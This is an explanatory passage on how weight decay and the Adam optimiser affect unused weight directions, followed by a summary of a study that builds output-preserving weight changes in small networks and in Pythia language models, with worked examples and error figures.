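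The column gets closer to zero the longer training runs. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate η and a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, each step multiplies a free weight by 1 − ηλ. If η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, 49% of the initial value remains after 72,000 steps, the equivalent of 3,000 epochs on 6,000 MNIST images in batches of 256. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, 74% of the initial value remains after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. The learning rate usually falls during training, which slows the shrinking.

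Whether the argument works also depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This doesn't affect the weights from a blank pixel, because their gradient is exactly zero. But in the earlier layer with f₃ = f₁ + f₂, it does affect the weights along the free direction c = (1, 1, −1). On the activations (1, 2, 3), the gradient for a row of weights is proportional to (1, 2, 3), which is perpendicular to c. Adam's first step makes all three entries equal in size, and the resulting direction (1, 1, 1) is not perpendicular to c. So Adam moves the weights along c even though the gradient has no component in that direction, and weight decay then has to counteract these movements. The weights along c may therefore settle at some non-zero value instead of decaying to zero.

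Directions that are weak but not unused are also less affected. In linear regression, if the data alone would give a direction of size σ the weight a, the penalty reduces it to

a · σ² / (σ² + λ).

At λ = 0.0001, the weight keeps 1% of its value if σ = 0.001, half if σ = 0.01, and 99% if σ = 0.1. Weight decay therefore protects against the chance correlations that He and colleagues describe only when σ² is not much larger than λ.

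Even complete decay doesn't guarantee the right answer on new data. In the same layer, decay leads to the shortest equivalent row, (5/3, −1/3, 4/3). On the new activations (1, 2, 4), this row gives 6.33, while (2, 0, 1) gives 6 and (3, 1, 0) gives 5. All three rows give 6.33 at the nearest point satisfying f₃ = f₁ + f₂, so the shortest row ignores the activations' deviation from that relation. This is sensible if the deviation is noise, but not if it carries information the task needs.

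Weight decay also shrinks the weights of dead neurons. It scales a dead neuron's incoming weights and bias by the same factor, so the preactivation keeps its sign and the neuron stays dead. If a new input activates the neuron after its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights have halved, it contributes a quarter of what it would have contributed at first.

### Learning weight changes that hold only on given inputs

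In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) construct weight changes that preserve a network's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, then test them on other inputs. Their explicit construction applies to a network with one hidden layer that has more neurons than there are chosen inputs. For n chosen inputs, they pick n neurons whose activations on those inputs are linearly independent, change the other neurons freely, and then recalculate the outgoing weights of those n neurons to restore the outputs.

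The smallest case has one input number, two sigmoid neurons and the output

y = u₁·s(v₁x) + u₂·s(v₂x), with s(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Let u₁ = u₂ = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0, so that y = 1 for every x. Raising v₂ to 2 increases the second neuron's activation at x = 1 from 0.5 to 0.881. Lowering u₁ to 0.238 cancels the increase, so y is still 1 at that input. But at x = −1, the new weights give y = 0.238.

For a network with H hidden neurons, d-dimensional inputs and m-dimensional outputs, the construction gives (H − n)(m + d) free directions when it protects n inputs, so it stops working once n reaches H. With H = 100, d = m = 10 and n = 20, that is 1,600 directions in a network of 2,000 weights. The bound n·k already guarantees at least 1,800 free directions, so the small sample could account for all 1,600.

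Zhao and colleagues also train a separate neural network to find such changes without giving it the formula. Its training objective penalises any effect on the protected outputs and rewards changes of a chosen size. It also requires two successive changes to have the same result as the corresponding single change.

They prove bounds on the errors that remain. Let ε₁ be the largest first-order change in the outputs per unit of movement, and ε₂ the largest error in the consistency condition. If M limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, a movement of length ℓ changes the protected outputs by at most

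(ε₁ + M·ε₂)·ℓ.

For ε₁ = 0.001, ε₂ = 0.0001, M = 10 and ℓ = 2, this is 0.004. The bound on the consistency error can grow exponentially with ℓ, so it is useful only for fairly short movements. Both bounds assume that ε₁ and ε₂ hold for all weights, but training checks only samples, and neither bound covers unprotected inputs.

In the small networks, the researchers applied the same changed weights to protected and fresh inputs. The errors below are relative to the typical size of the output, and 95% of the changes in a typical run had smaller ones:

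| Network | Protected inputs | Typical change in the weights | Error on protected inputs | Error on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 | 12% | 0.004% | 11% |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 6% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| Tanh | 24 | 1.5% | 0.08% | 0.36% |
| GELU | 24 | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.55% |

The error on fresh inputs is about 2,500 times as large as the error on protected inputs when one input is protected, but only four to six times as large when 24 are. Protecting more inputs leaves less room for changes that affect other inputs, but the weights also moved less in those runs, so the table doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Only two of the five tanh runs and two of the five GELU runs met all the accuracy targets.

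A repeat of the experiment used Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. It changed the incoming weights of one MLP neuron and used 16 other neurons to compensate, with the aim of protecting the logits on the first 16 tokens of a text. These changes altered the protected logits by about 1.5 parts per million, close to the error from rounding alone. Random changes of the same size altered them by 193 parts per million. In the smaller Pythia-160M, with eight protected tokens, random changes altered the logits only about 3.5 times as much as the compensated changes did.

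The same edits to Pythia-1B changed the logits by 21 parts per million on the continuation of the protected text and by 22 on unrelated articles. Both changes are about 14 or 15 times the change on the protected tokens, but they are still tiny, partly because the edits changed the selected weights by only 0.07%.
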